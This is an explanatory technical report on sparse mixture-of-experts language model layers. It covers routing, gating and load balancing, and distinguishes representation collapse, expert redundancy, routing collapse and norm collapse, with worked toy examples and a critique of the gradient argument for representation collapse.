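# Representation collapse and redundancy among experts in sparse mixture-of-experts models

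## How a sparse mixture-of-experts layer works and what capacity it adds

A sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in a neural network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them on each token (a word or word fragment). A model with such layers can store hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while doing only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model. Several well-known families of language models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Mixtral, use MoE layers. Researchers disagree about how much of the stored capacity is useful, because the basic design doesn't prevent several experts from learning the same thing.

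In 1991, Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed training several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network that weighted their outputs. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built layers with up to thousands of experts and ran only a handful for each input. In 2021, the Switch Transformer, also from Google, simplified the scheme to one expert per token.

### One token's path through the layer

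A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of $d$ numbers for each token. This list is the token's hidden state. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block changes the hidden state twice. First, attention brings in information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately: it expands the $d$ numbers into a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to $d$ numbers. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, write the version that Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE use as

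$$f(h) = W_{down}\,(W_{up}h \odot \mathrm{Act}(W_{gate}h)),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, the three $W$s are weight matrices, Act is the non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The length of the expanded list is the layer's width.

The block adds the feed-forward layer's output to the incoming hidden state through a residual connection, so each layer adjusts a running total instead of replacing it.

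An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with $N$ of them, the experts, and puts a router in front. The router stores one learned vector $e_i$ for each expert, the expert embedding, which in the standard design has the same length $d$ as the hidden state. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, write the score of expert $i$ as a dot product, $s_i = h \cdot e_i$: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The score is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the embedding, and it also grows with the length of the embedding. Top-k routing then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. Each surviving expert processes $h$, the layer multiplies its output by a weight $g_i$ (the gate), and the sum joins the hidden state:

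$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i\, f_i(h).$$

Take a toy layer with four experts, $k = 2$, and a hidden state of only three numbers, $h = (1, 2, -1)$.

| Expert | Embedding | Score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | does not run |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | does not run |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.27 |

Experts 2 and 4 have the highest scores, so the router selects them. Suppose expert 2 outputs (0, 1, 2) and expert 4 outputs (2, 0, −1). The weighted sum is (0.54, 0.73, 1.19), and adding it to $h$ gives the new hidden state (1.54, 2.73, 0.19). Experts 1 and 3 need no computation beyond the scoring, and because they contribute nothing to the output, they receive no gradient from this token.

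The gates in the table come from a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Mixtral takes the softmax over the winning scores only, as Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, set out. The models of Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, take it over all $N$ scores and then discard the losers, which in the toy layer would give gates of 0.64 and 0.24 and a weaker total correction. A third option is the sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(-s))$, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the others. DeepSeek-V3, a later model from the same Chinese company, applies a sigmoid and then divides by the winners' total, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That would give the toy experts 0.55 and 0.45, so the choice of gate alone can turn a clear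 favourite into a near tie. (Real models also rescale $h$ before the router and the experts receive it, a step that the equations above leave out.)

### Stored parameters and used parameters

Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B has $d = 4{,}096$, eight experts per layer, an expert width of 14,336, and $k = 2$. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 176 million parameters. The eight experts in a layer have 1.41 billion parameters, and the router adds only about 33,000 (8 × 4,096). Each token uses two experts, or 352 million parameters. Over 32 layers, the experts have 45.1 billion parameters, of which each token uses 11.3 billion. The attention weights and vocabulary tables, which are always active, make up the rest of the 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters that Jiang and colleagues report.

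Total parameters are all the parameters the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses on one token. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Raising $N$ while keeping $k$ fixed increases total parameters but barely changes active parameters.

The gap between stored and used parameters can be much wider than Mixtral's. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 small experts per layer and runs eight for each token. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of model outputs, lists the model's dimensions as $d = 2{,}048$ with an expert width of 768. With those dimensions, a layer holds 604 million expert parameters and uses 38 million of them, or one sixteenth. The share of experts that run is easily confused with the share of the whole model's parameters that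 run. The latter is higher, at 3.3 billion of 30.5 billion by the count in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), again because attention and vocabulary tables run for every token.

Storing more parameters than the model uses on each token can help because some parameters matter only for certain inputs. An ordinary (dense) model computes with every parameter on every token, so weights that matter only for Portuguese spelling add computation even when the text is Python code. An MoE layer can store weights for both and compute only with the ones that the router selects.

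Small controlled experiments support this, at least when the comparison is with a dense model of the same active size. Dai and colleagues trained a dense model with 0.2 billion parameters and a Switch-style MoE model with 2.0 billion total and 0.2 billion active parameters, both on 100 billion tokens. On the Pile, a mixed collection of text, the prediction error (loss) was 2.060 for the dense model and 1.881 for the MoE model. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 4.9 to 8.9 percent. A third model, the same size as the Switch model, assigned tokens to experts by a fixed hash function instead of a learned router and reached a loss of 1.932. The extra parameters therefore provided roughly 70 percent of the reduction in loss even without learned routing.

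In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with larger models, comparing a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters to an MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion. The MoE model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. Training time fell by only about half, because the MoE model processed 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU and the dense model processed 37,500. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reported that its MoE models performed about as well as its dense models while using a fifth of the active parameters.

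All of these comparisons are easy for the MoE model to win, since it has several times as many parameters as the model it is compared with and needs only some of them to be useful. A dense model with the same *total* parameters, all used on every token, is a stronger baseline, and Dai and colleagues treat its performance as the upper limit for an MoE model.

There is also some theory. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, consider the simplest possible experts, each of which outputs one constant. Averaging constants with fixed weights yields another constant, however many there are. With a router, which can weight the constants differently in different regions of the input space, the layer can approximate any continuous function of bounded size if it has enough experts, even when only $k$ of them run at a time. For a fixed $N$, and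 functions whose slope is at most $L$ on a $d$-dimensional cube, they bound the worst-case error by

$$\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\lfloor (N/k)^{1/d} \rfloor},$$

where the brackets round down to a whole number. The ratio $N/k$ does the work here, and in two dimensions a ratio of 16 cuts the bound to a quarter. At $d = 2{,}048$, however, the rounded term is 1, and the bound is no better than the one for a single constant. The theorem makes the intuition about stored capacity respectable without saying much about networks of realistic size, whose experts are in any case far richer than constants.

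### Keeping every expert in use

Without a countermeasure, top-k routing tends to become unbalanced early in training. An expert that happens to receive more tokens at the start gets more training signal, improves faster, and may then receive still more tokens. The router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, a failure called routing collapse. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with no countermeasure and found that its first MoE layer initially sent every token to one expert. Later a second expert received some, but the others stayed almost idle, "dead weights" that took up GPU memory. Unbalanced routing can also slow training, because large models spread their experts over many GPUs and each training step has to wait for the busiest one.

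Load balancing is any device that spreads tokens evenly across experts. The older of its two usual forms is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error:

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

$f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $N = 64$ experts and one expert per token, the sum times $N$ equals 1 when the load is even and 64 when every token goes to the same expert with probability 1. Since $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, training can only lower the penalty through $P_i$, and the gradient is largest for the experts with the most tokens.

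This push takes no account of the text, so it can drive a token away from the expert that suits it best merely because that expert is popular. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01 and found that weak penalties allowed routing collapse, while strong ones noticeably hurt the model's predictions. Published settings reflect this compromise. Muennighoff and colleagues used 0.01, and Dai and colleagues used 0.001 for their 16-billion-parameter model.

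Wang and colleagues instead give each expert a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top $k$ but ignores when it calculates the gate. After each training batch, the algorithm uses a small fixed step to lower the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raise the bias of those that received fewer. Their models use sigmoid scores, which in the toy layer are 0.50, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.73 for experts 1 to 4. If overloading has lowered expert 4's bias to −0.15 and neglect has raised expert 1's to +0.10, their adjusted scores are 0.58 and 0.60. Expert 1 then runs in place of expert 4, with a gate that still depends on its original score of 0.50. At the preferred step of 0.001, moving a bias by 0.15 takes at least 150 batches.

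In their tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert exceeded the average load by 4 percent with the bias and by 52 percent with the auxiliary loss. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved only from 7.97 with the loss to 7.92 with the bias, so the evidence for the bias is stronger on balance than on quality. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the bias and kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Qwen3 kept an auxiliary loss, computed over the whole training batch. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the auxiliary loss as the standard remedy and the bias as the way to avoid its gradient conflict.

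Either way, load balancing acts on token counts. It ensures that every expert gets trained on something, and leaves open what each one learns.

### Smaller experts, shared experts

Dai and colleagues changed the basic design in two ways that many later models have copied. The first change, fine-grained experts, divides the width of each expert by $m$, multiplies the number of experts by $m$, and runs $m$ times as many per token. The total and active expert parameter counts stay the same, but the router has far more combinations to choose from. With 16 experts and $k = 2$, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert in four gives 64 experts with $k = 8$, and about 4.4 billion possible sets.

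The second is the shared expert, which runs on every token, beside the routed ones and without a gate:

$$h' = h + \sum_{\text{shared}} f_j(h) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i f_i(h).$$

The shared expert is meant to learn the knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Model builders disagree on its value. Qwen3 dropped the shared expert that the Qwen2.5 MoE models had, and the 2026 models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 brought one back.

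The table lists the models used in most research on expert redundancy. It also includes a 2026 model, whose dimensions come from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). OLMoE is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the table, "experts" means routed experts per layer.

| Model | Experts | $k$ | Shared | $d$ | Expert width | Total / active parameters |
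|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 47B / 13B |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 2,048 | 1,408 | 16.4B / 2.8B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 6.9B / 1.3B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | 768 | 30.5B / 3.3B |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 | 2,048 | 512 | 35B / about 3B |

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) includes two more 2026 models in its survey of expert geometry. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has 128 routed experts and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256, and both run eight routed experts and one shared expert on each token. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 experts and runs ten of them plus a shared one. This leaves about 4.3 percent of its parameters active on any token, according to the figures in *What Broke & Why* (2026). In Mixtral the figure was 28 percent.

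## Four different failures that are called collapse

A layer can have a perfectly even load and still waste most of its parameters. Papers on mixture-of-experts models describe several kinds of waste and use the word "collapse" for nearly all of them. Four failures need separate names:

- Representation collapse: tokens' hidden states shrink toward the expert embeddings, so tokens that should differ become nearly alike.
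- Expert redundancy: several experts compute much the same function, or the experts together cover less than their number suggests.
- Routing collapse: the router sends most tokens to a few experts.
- Norm collapse: an expert's weights shrink until its output hardly matters, even though tokens still reach it. (The norm of a weight matrix is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

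### How the wording drifted

Routing collapse has the longest history. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that their router tended to end up sending every input to the same few experts. Wang and colleagues call this routing collapse in their 2024 paper on the balancing bias, and credit Shazeer and colleagues with the observation.

Chi and colleagues brought the phrase "representation collapse" to mixture-of-experts models in 2022. They took it from research on ordinary classifiers, where the hidden states of all examples in a class can become almost identical late in training. From the form of the gradient, they argued that training pushes each hidden state toward the embedding of the expert that processes it, so tokens that share an expert drift together. They measured the effect with

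$$RC = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}),$$

which is roughly the spread of hidden states within the group of tokens that go to one expert, divided by the spread between the groups. A lower value means more collapse. The measure involves only hidden states and expert assignments, and the experts' own weights don't enter it.

A year later, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying the Mixture-of-Experts Representation for Language Models with Orthogonal Optimizer*, named two "degeneracies", one in which a single expert dominates and another, which they call homogeneous representation, in which the experts end up alike. "Representation" now referred to what the experts learn instead of the tokens' hidden states. They built layers of four experts from BERT, an older language model, by copying its feed-forward layer four times. After fine-tuning, more than 99 percent of the weights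 differed by less than 0.001 between experts. This is weak evidence that experts grow alike, because these started as exact copies and had only a short fine-tuning run in which to separate.

*SimSMoE* (Do, Le and Tran, 2024) uses Chi and colleagues' term "representation collapse" for a state in which either few experts receive tokens or all experts learn similar representations. It credits the discovery and proof of this collapse to their 2022 paper, but the derivation in that paper covers neither condition. The derivation is about hidden states, and a reader who follows the citation could easily take it as a proof that experts become copies of each other.

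Papers since then have used the terms even less consistently. *Robust Experts* (2025) uses "dying expert" to mean routing collapse. Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, call the same failure "expert collapse" and report that their image classifiers avoided it because the load stayed balanced. They needed a separate test of which image classes went to which expert to show that the experts had divided the work. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes routing collapse as a cause of representation collapse.

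Li, Jin and colleagues, in a 2026 blog post on models with 512 experts per layer, divide "expert collapse" into over-specialization, which is routing collapse, and under-specialization, which is mostly expert redundancy. In under-specialization, the load stays even, but many experts respond to similar tokens and add little. In their runs, later layers were more prone to routing collapse and early layers to redundancy. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, use "silent expert collapse" for norm collapse, which they found while training models with 768 experts per layer. Gor, Dave and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* that "collapse" can refer to different concepts, then use "expert collapse" only for uneven load.

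### Measuring the load

Routing collapse is the only one of the four failures that the usual training measurements can detect directly, because nearly all of those measurements summarize the load across experts.

*Robust Experts* notes that the self-reinforcing imbalance behind routing collapse can start with the random initial weights, which give the experts unequal scores before training begins. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the process to two experts and one equation. In this model, softmax routing with positive feedback is enough to produce an abrupt jump to uneven load. The model also has hysteresis, meaning that the load can stay uneven after the feedback returns to the level at which the jump occurred. A model this small shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains imbalance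 in a real network.

The simplest measure is an expert's load share, the fraction of tokens it processes. If the load is perfectly even, every share equals $k/N$, or 3.125 percent for 64 experts and $k = 2$. Gor and colleagues treat a share below $k/N$ as a warning sign but not a definition of collapse. It would be a poor definition because any unevenness puts some expert below $k/N$.

MaxVio, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper, describes only the busiest expert:

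$$\mathrm{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i \mathrm{Load}_i - \overline{\mathrm{Load}}}{\overline{\mathrm{Load}}}.$$

MaxVio runs from 0 to $N/k - 1$, and recent training runs still produce high values. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that the busiest expert in the first MoE layer of a large model received 2.2 to 2.7 times its fair share late in training, a MaxVio of 1.2 to 1.7. That model used Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). With AdamW, the more common optimiser, the busiest expert received 1.07 times its fair share.

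Two other measures use every expert's load. Let $q_i$ be expert $i$'s share of all assignments, so that the shares add up to 1 whatever $k$ is. Then

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}{\ln N}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

$H$ is the routing entropy, scaled so that an even load gives 1. $N_2$ is an effective count of busy experts. It equals $s$ if the tokens are spread evenly over $s$ experts, and two busy copies of the same expert count as two. Some researchers also compute an entropy from the router's probabilities for a single token. This measures how decisive the router is and can be low while the load is even. The dead-expert count is the number of experts that receive no tokens, or fewer than some threshold, in a sample.

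Token counts don't measure how much weight each expert's output gets. If one expert processes 100 tokens with a gate of 0.9 and another processes 900 tokens with a gate of 0.1, both have a total gate weight of 90, though the second has nine times the load. Shazeer and colleagues first added a loss that equalised total gate weight, then needed a second one to equalise token counts. Li, Jin and colleagues had the opposite problem, balanced token counts with unequal gate weights, and now compute MaxVio on both quantities.

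The load can also be even when the router prefers some experts to others. In a test run from the Muon paper, 53 percent of the selected experts would not have been chosen without the balancing bias, against 26 percent with AdamW. Experts with a low load can still be useful. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, trained small models that pass each token through the same layers several times. They switched off the least-used experts, which together carried 10 percent of the traffic, and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups carrying the same traffic. In seven of eight models, losing the least-used experts hurt more than losing the average random group.

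### Four versions of one small layer

A toy layer shows how the four failures differ. It has four experts and sends each token to one of them with a gate value of 1. Hidden states are points on a plane, and the expert embeddings are unit vectors pointing right, up, left and down. In the healthy state, each expert receives 100 of the 400 tokens. The hidden states of these tokens lie 0.5 from the tip of the expert's embedding, 25 in each of the same four directions. The experts compute four different functions, their weights have a normal size, and the RC measure is 0.5.

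If all four experts had the same weights and nothing else changed, three quarters of the expert parameters would be copies, and deleting three experts would leave every output the same. This failure is expert redundancy. The router would still send each token where it did before, so every measure of load would keep its healthy value. A measure of router confidence wouldn't detect the redundancy either, because, as Wang, Ma and colleagues write, "even identical expert functions can coexist with balanced, confident routing".

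Real layers can move in this direction because load is only the number of tokens an expert receives, and two experts can receive equal numbers of the same kinds of token. A router that assigned each token to one of four experts uniformly at random would balance the load almost perfectly while training every expert on the same mixture of text. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found something similar in classifiers that learned five to eight tasks at once. Load-balancing losses evened out the load further, but the share of each expert's gradient that came from its main task stayed about the same as without them.

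To illustrate routing collapse, we can restore the four different experts and change the text so that 388 of the 400 hidden states fall in the right-hand quarter of the plane, where they are still well spread out. Expert 1 then processes 97 percent of the tokens and the others 1 percent each. MaxVio is 2.88 out of a possible 3, and the effective count $N_2$ is 1.06. The dead-expert count is still zero, because each of the other three experts receives four tokens. A threshold of, say, a tenth of the fair share would count all three as dead.

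Representation collapse occurs if every hidden state in the original text moves closer to its nearest embedding, so that the distance is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Each token keeps the same expert, and RC falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The experts are still different, but each one receives 100 nearly identical inputs and returns 100 nearly identical outputs, so the layer's outputs distinguish four groups of tokens and little else.

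Norm collapse would occur if the hidden states were restored to their earlier values and every expert weight shrank to a tenth of its size. An expert in a modern language model multiplies the effects of three weight matrices, so its output would fall to roughly a thousandth of its original size. The layer would then add almost nothing to the hidden state, although each expert would still process 100 tokens.

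| Case | Load shares (%) | Routing entropy | Dead experts | Failure present | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical experts | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0 | Expert redundancy | Load share, entropy, dead count, loss |
| One dominant expert | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 0 | Routing collapse | Dead count, often loss |
| Clustered hidden states | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0 | Representation collapse | Load share, entropy, dead count, loss |
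| Near-zero weights | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0 | Norm collapse | Load share, entropy, dead count, loss |

These failures go unnoticed in the training loss for a different reason. Wasted capacity can leave the loss higher than it would otherwise be, but the loss still falls during training, and a single run has no healthy run to compare it with. Jin and colleagues saw both training and validation loss decrease normally while the experts in their lower layers shrank. Extreme routing collapse, however, can show up in the loss. When the Muon paper used AdamW for the router and Muon for the rest of the model, the loss spiked ten times over three runs, and each time the busiest expert had more than seven times its fair share of the load. The runs that used Muon throughout had no spikes, despite the lasting overload in their first MoE layer.

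If four experts all produce outputs near zero, those outputs differ little in absolute terms, so a measure based on absolute differences would also indicate redundancy. The outputs still differ when scaled back to normal size. If only one expert's output shrinks, the ambiguity disappears because that output no longer resembles the others.

### What would link the failures

Each version of the toy layer has only one of the four failures, so no failure implies another by definition. In a real training run, one failure can still lead to another, depending on the optimiser, the data or the starting weights.

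Routing collapse can lead to norm collapse through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) notes that weight decay can change parameters whose current gradient is zero. Without weight decay, an expert that received no gradient would stay the same size. With the settings that Wang, Ma and colleagues used (a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1), it would lose 0.003 percent of its size per step and shrink to about a quarter of its original size after 45,000 steps.

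Routing collapse leads to redundancy if the experts begin as copies of one another, as they did in Liu and colleagues' BERT models, because copies that receive few or no tokens are barely trained and so remain nearly identical. Neglected experts that begin with independent random weights would stay different from each other but would be no more useful.

Representation collapse can cause routing collapse if the hidden states gather in one place. The router's scores are linear, so the scores of expert $i$ for two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$ differ by $(h - h') \cdot e_i$, which is at most the distance between the hidden states times the length of $e_i$. Tokens with nearby hidden states therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) confirmed in five pretrained models that tokens with similar hidden states use similar experts. The toy layer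 avoids routing collapse because its hidden states gather in four places, one for each expert.

Conversely, Chi and colleagues suggest that representation collapse may do more harm when one expert dominates, because more tokens then drift toward the same embedding. This requires the pull they derived to be strong enough to matter against everything else that shapes a hidden state.

*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) argues that the auxiliary loss used to prevent routing collapse can make experts more redundant. It identifies experts receiving similar sets of tokens as the main source of redundancy, and argues that the loss can increase this overlap. When the router's probabilities are nearly uniform, a small change in a hidden state is enough to send the token to a different expert. Hidden states change quickly early in training, so tokens keep moving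 between experts, and the experts end up learning from much the same text.

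## The argument that routing collapses hidden representations

Chi and colleagues based their argument for representation collapse on a formula for the gradient passed back from the router to earlier layers. From this formula, they concluded that hidden states drift into a small part of the available space and that each one drifts toward the embedding of the expert that processes it. The formula is correct, but both conclusions need additional assumptions.

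### The gradient that passes through the router

The derivation starts with top-1 routing, in which only the expert with the highest score runs. Call it expert $k$. The gate is a softmax over all $N$ scores, so the layer computes

$$h' = h + S_k f_k(h), \qquad S_j = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_j)}{\sum_i \exp(h \cdot e_i)}.$$

Training works backwards from the loss. It first finds the gradient at the layer's output $h'$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, written here as $\nabla$. To get the gradient at the input $h$, it multiplies $\nabla$ by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The hidden state enters the formula for $h'$ in three places: on its own, inside the expert, and inside the gate. The Jacobian therefore splits into

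$$J_1 = I + S_k J_{f_k}, \qquad J_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{N} S_k(\delta_{kj} - S_j)\, f_k(h)\, e_j^\top.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, $J_{f_k}$ is the expert's own Jacobian, and $\delta_{kj}$ equals 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. $J_1$ gives the effect of $h$ on the output when the gate stays fixed, and $J_2$ gives the effect through the gate alone. Multiplying out the gate's part gives

$$J_2^\top \nabla = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j e_j, \qquad c_j = S_k(\delta_{kj} - S_j)\,(f_k(h) \cdot \nabla).$$

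The signal that passes through the gate is always a weighted sum of expert embeddings. Chi and colleagues show that this also holds for top-k routing, where the sum includes only the selected experts.

The $N$ expert embeddings can span at most $N$ dimensions, and their model had 32 experts and 768-dimensional hidden states. They conclude that the routing mechanism collapses hidden states toward an $N$-dimensional subspace and leaves most of the space unused. They also derive the pull toward an expert's embedding from the same sum, which they argue makes tokens that share an expert harder for later layers to distinguish.

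The sum has a simpler form, which makes these steps easier to check:

$$J_2^\top \nabla = S_k\, a\,(e_k - \bar e), \qquad a = f_k(h) \cdot \nabla, \qquad \bar e = \sum_j S_j e_j.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average embedding, weighted by the router's probabilities. For any single token, the gate's signal lies along the line between $\bar e$ and the chosen expert's embedding.

### Does the formula imply a small subspace?

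The full gradient on the hidden state has three parts:

$$\nabla + S_k J_{f_k}^\top \nabla + S_k\, a\,(e_k - \bar e).$$

The leading $\nabla$ comes from the identity matrix in $J_1$, which is there because of the residual connection. It is the gradient from the layers above, passed on unchanged, and it can point in any of the 768 dimensions. The gate can add a pull within a 32-dimensional subspace, but the sum can still point in any direction because nothing in the formula removes the other 736 dimensions.

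The importance of the extra pull depends on its size relative to the other two parts, which Chi and colleagues don't report. The formula suggests it is often small, because the coefficient on $e_k$ contains the factor $S_k(1 - S_k)$, which is never larger than 0.25. The factor falls to 0.03 when all 32 experts tie and to 0.01 when the router gives its chosen expert a probability of 0.99.

Later papers have repeated the argument in forms that are harder to defend. Do, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, write the Jacobian without the identity matrix, which is accurate for the expert branch alone but omits the residual connection. They conclude that routing restricts the layer's output to $N$ dimensions. This doesn't follow even for the expert branch. The embeddings appear in $J_2$ as $e_j^\top$, on the input side, so they limit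 which changes in the hidden state can affect the gate. The resulting change in the output points along $f_k(h)$, which need not lie near the embeddings.

The dimension count also depends on how many experts a model has. The table compares the number of routed experts per layer with $d$ for Chi and colleagues' encoder (a model that reads whole texts) and several later models. Most of the figures for the later models come from *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026), a paper on more efficient routers for very large numbers of experts.

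| Model | Experts per layer ($N$) | Hidden size ($d$) | $N/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder from 2022 | 32 | 768 | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 6,144 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 7,168 | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 128 | 2,880 | 4.4% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 384 | 7,168 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 2,048 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 512 | 2,048 | 25% |

$N$ is still much smaller than $d$ in several of the largest models, at about the same ratio as in 2022. This condition holds much less strongly for the Qwen models with many small experts. Wong and colleagues point out that the mechanism depends on it, and they trained a model with 8,192 experts and a hidden size of 512, for which the condition fails completely.

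The 2022 encoder also had only one sparse layer. Modern models have dozens, each with its own expert embeddings, and residual connections carry the signal from every later router back to the early hidden states. In gpt-oss-120b, 36 layers of 128 experts have 4,608 embeddings in total, more than the 2,880 dimensions of the hidden state, so the routers' combined signal could in principle cover the whole space.

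However, the embeddings in a single layer may span far fewer than $N$ dimensions in practice. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) reports that the embeddings in OLMoE's router become more correlated with each other in deeper layers. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* links such similarity to the auxiliary load-balancing loss. In two 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their balancing method, the average cosine similarity between embeddings (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 in the model with the balancing bias.

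Similar embeddings would give a narrower subspace but also a weaker pull. The coefficients $c_j$ sum to zero, so any component that all the embeddings share cancels out and only their differences remain. If the embeddings have equal length, the similarities in the two models imply that those differences are about 26 to 33 percent shorter with the loss than with the bias.

### Does a hidden state move toward its expert?

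Gradient descent changes things in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the step size is $\eta$, the gate's signal asks for the change

$$\Delta h = -\eta\, S_k\, a\,(e_k - \bar e).$$

Adding a little more of the expert's output, $\varepsilon f_k(h)$, to $h'$ would change the loss by about $\varepsilon a$. Since $\eta$ and $S_k$ are positive, $\Delta h$ points toward the expert's embedding $e_k$ when the output lowers the loss ($a < 0$) and away from it when the output raises the loss ($a > 0$).

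The four-expert toy layer from the start of this report shows both cases. With top-1 routing and a softmax over all four scores, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.24, so expert 2 runs and outputs (0, 1, 2). The vector from the average embedding to expert 2's embedding is (−0.32, 0.36, −0.12). If the gradient at the output is (1, 0, −0.5), then $a = -1$ and the gate's signal contributes a change of (−0.21, 0.23, −0.08) times the step size, toward expert 2. If the last entry of the gradient is +0.5 instead, then $a = +1$ and this change reverses. The identity matrix contributes (−1, 0, 0.5) in the first case and (−1, 0, −0.5) in the second, regardless of the embeddings.

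These pushes should partly cancel over a whole training run. Training can make an expert's output larger or smaller by changing the expert's weights. Once training settles, neither change lowers the loss, so (leaving weight decay aside) the sum of $S_k a$ over all of the expert's tokens is zero. The signal then pulls some of those tokens closer and pushes others away. A net pull can last only while a larger output would still lower the loss.

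With several active experts, the pull becomes a comparison among them. For a softmax taken over the winners only, as in Mixtral, *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to winner $j$'s score as

$$g_j\Big(a_j - \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i a_i\Big).$$

The hidden state therefore moves toward $e_j$ only if expert $j$ lowers the loss more than the weighted average of the active experts does. With two active experts, the signal pulls the hidden state toward one embedding and pushes it away from the other with equal strength. With one active expert, this kind of gate always equals 1, so the signal vanishes.

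Training changes only the weights, and the network recomputes the hidden state $h$ of every token from the weights of the earlier layers. The argument above simplifies this by treating $h$ as if training could move it directly. A weight change that moves one token's hidden state toward its expert also moves every other token's, and the same weights also receive the unrestricted part of the gradient.

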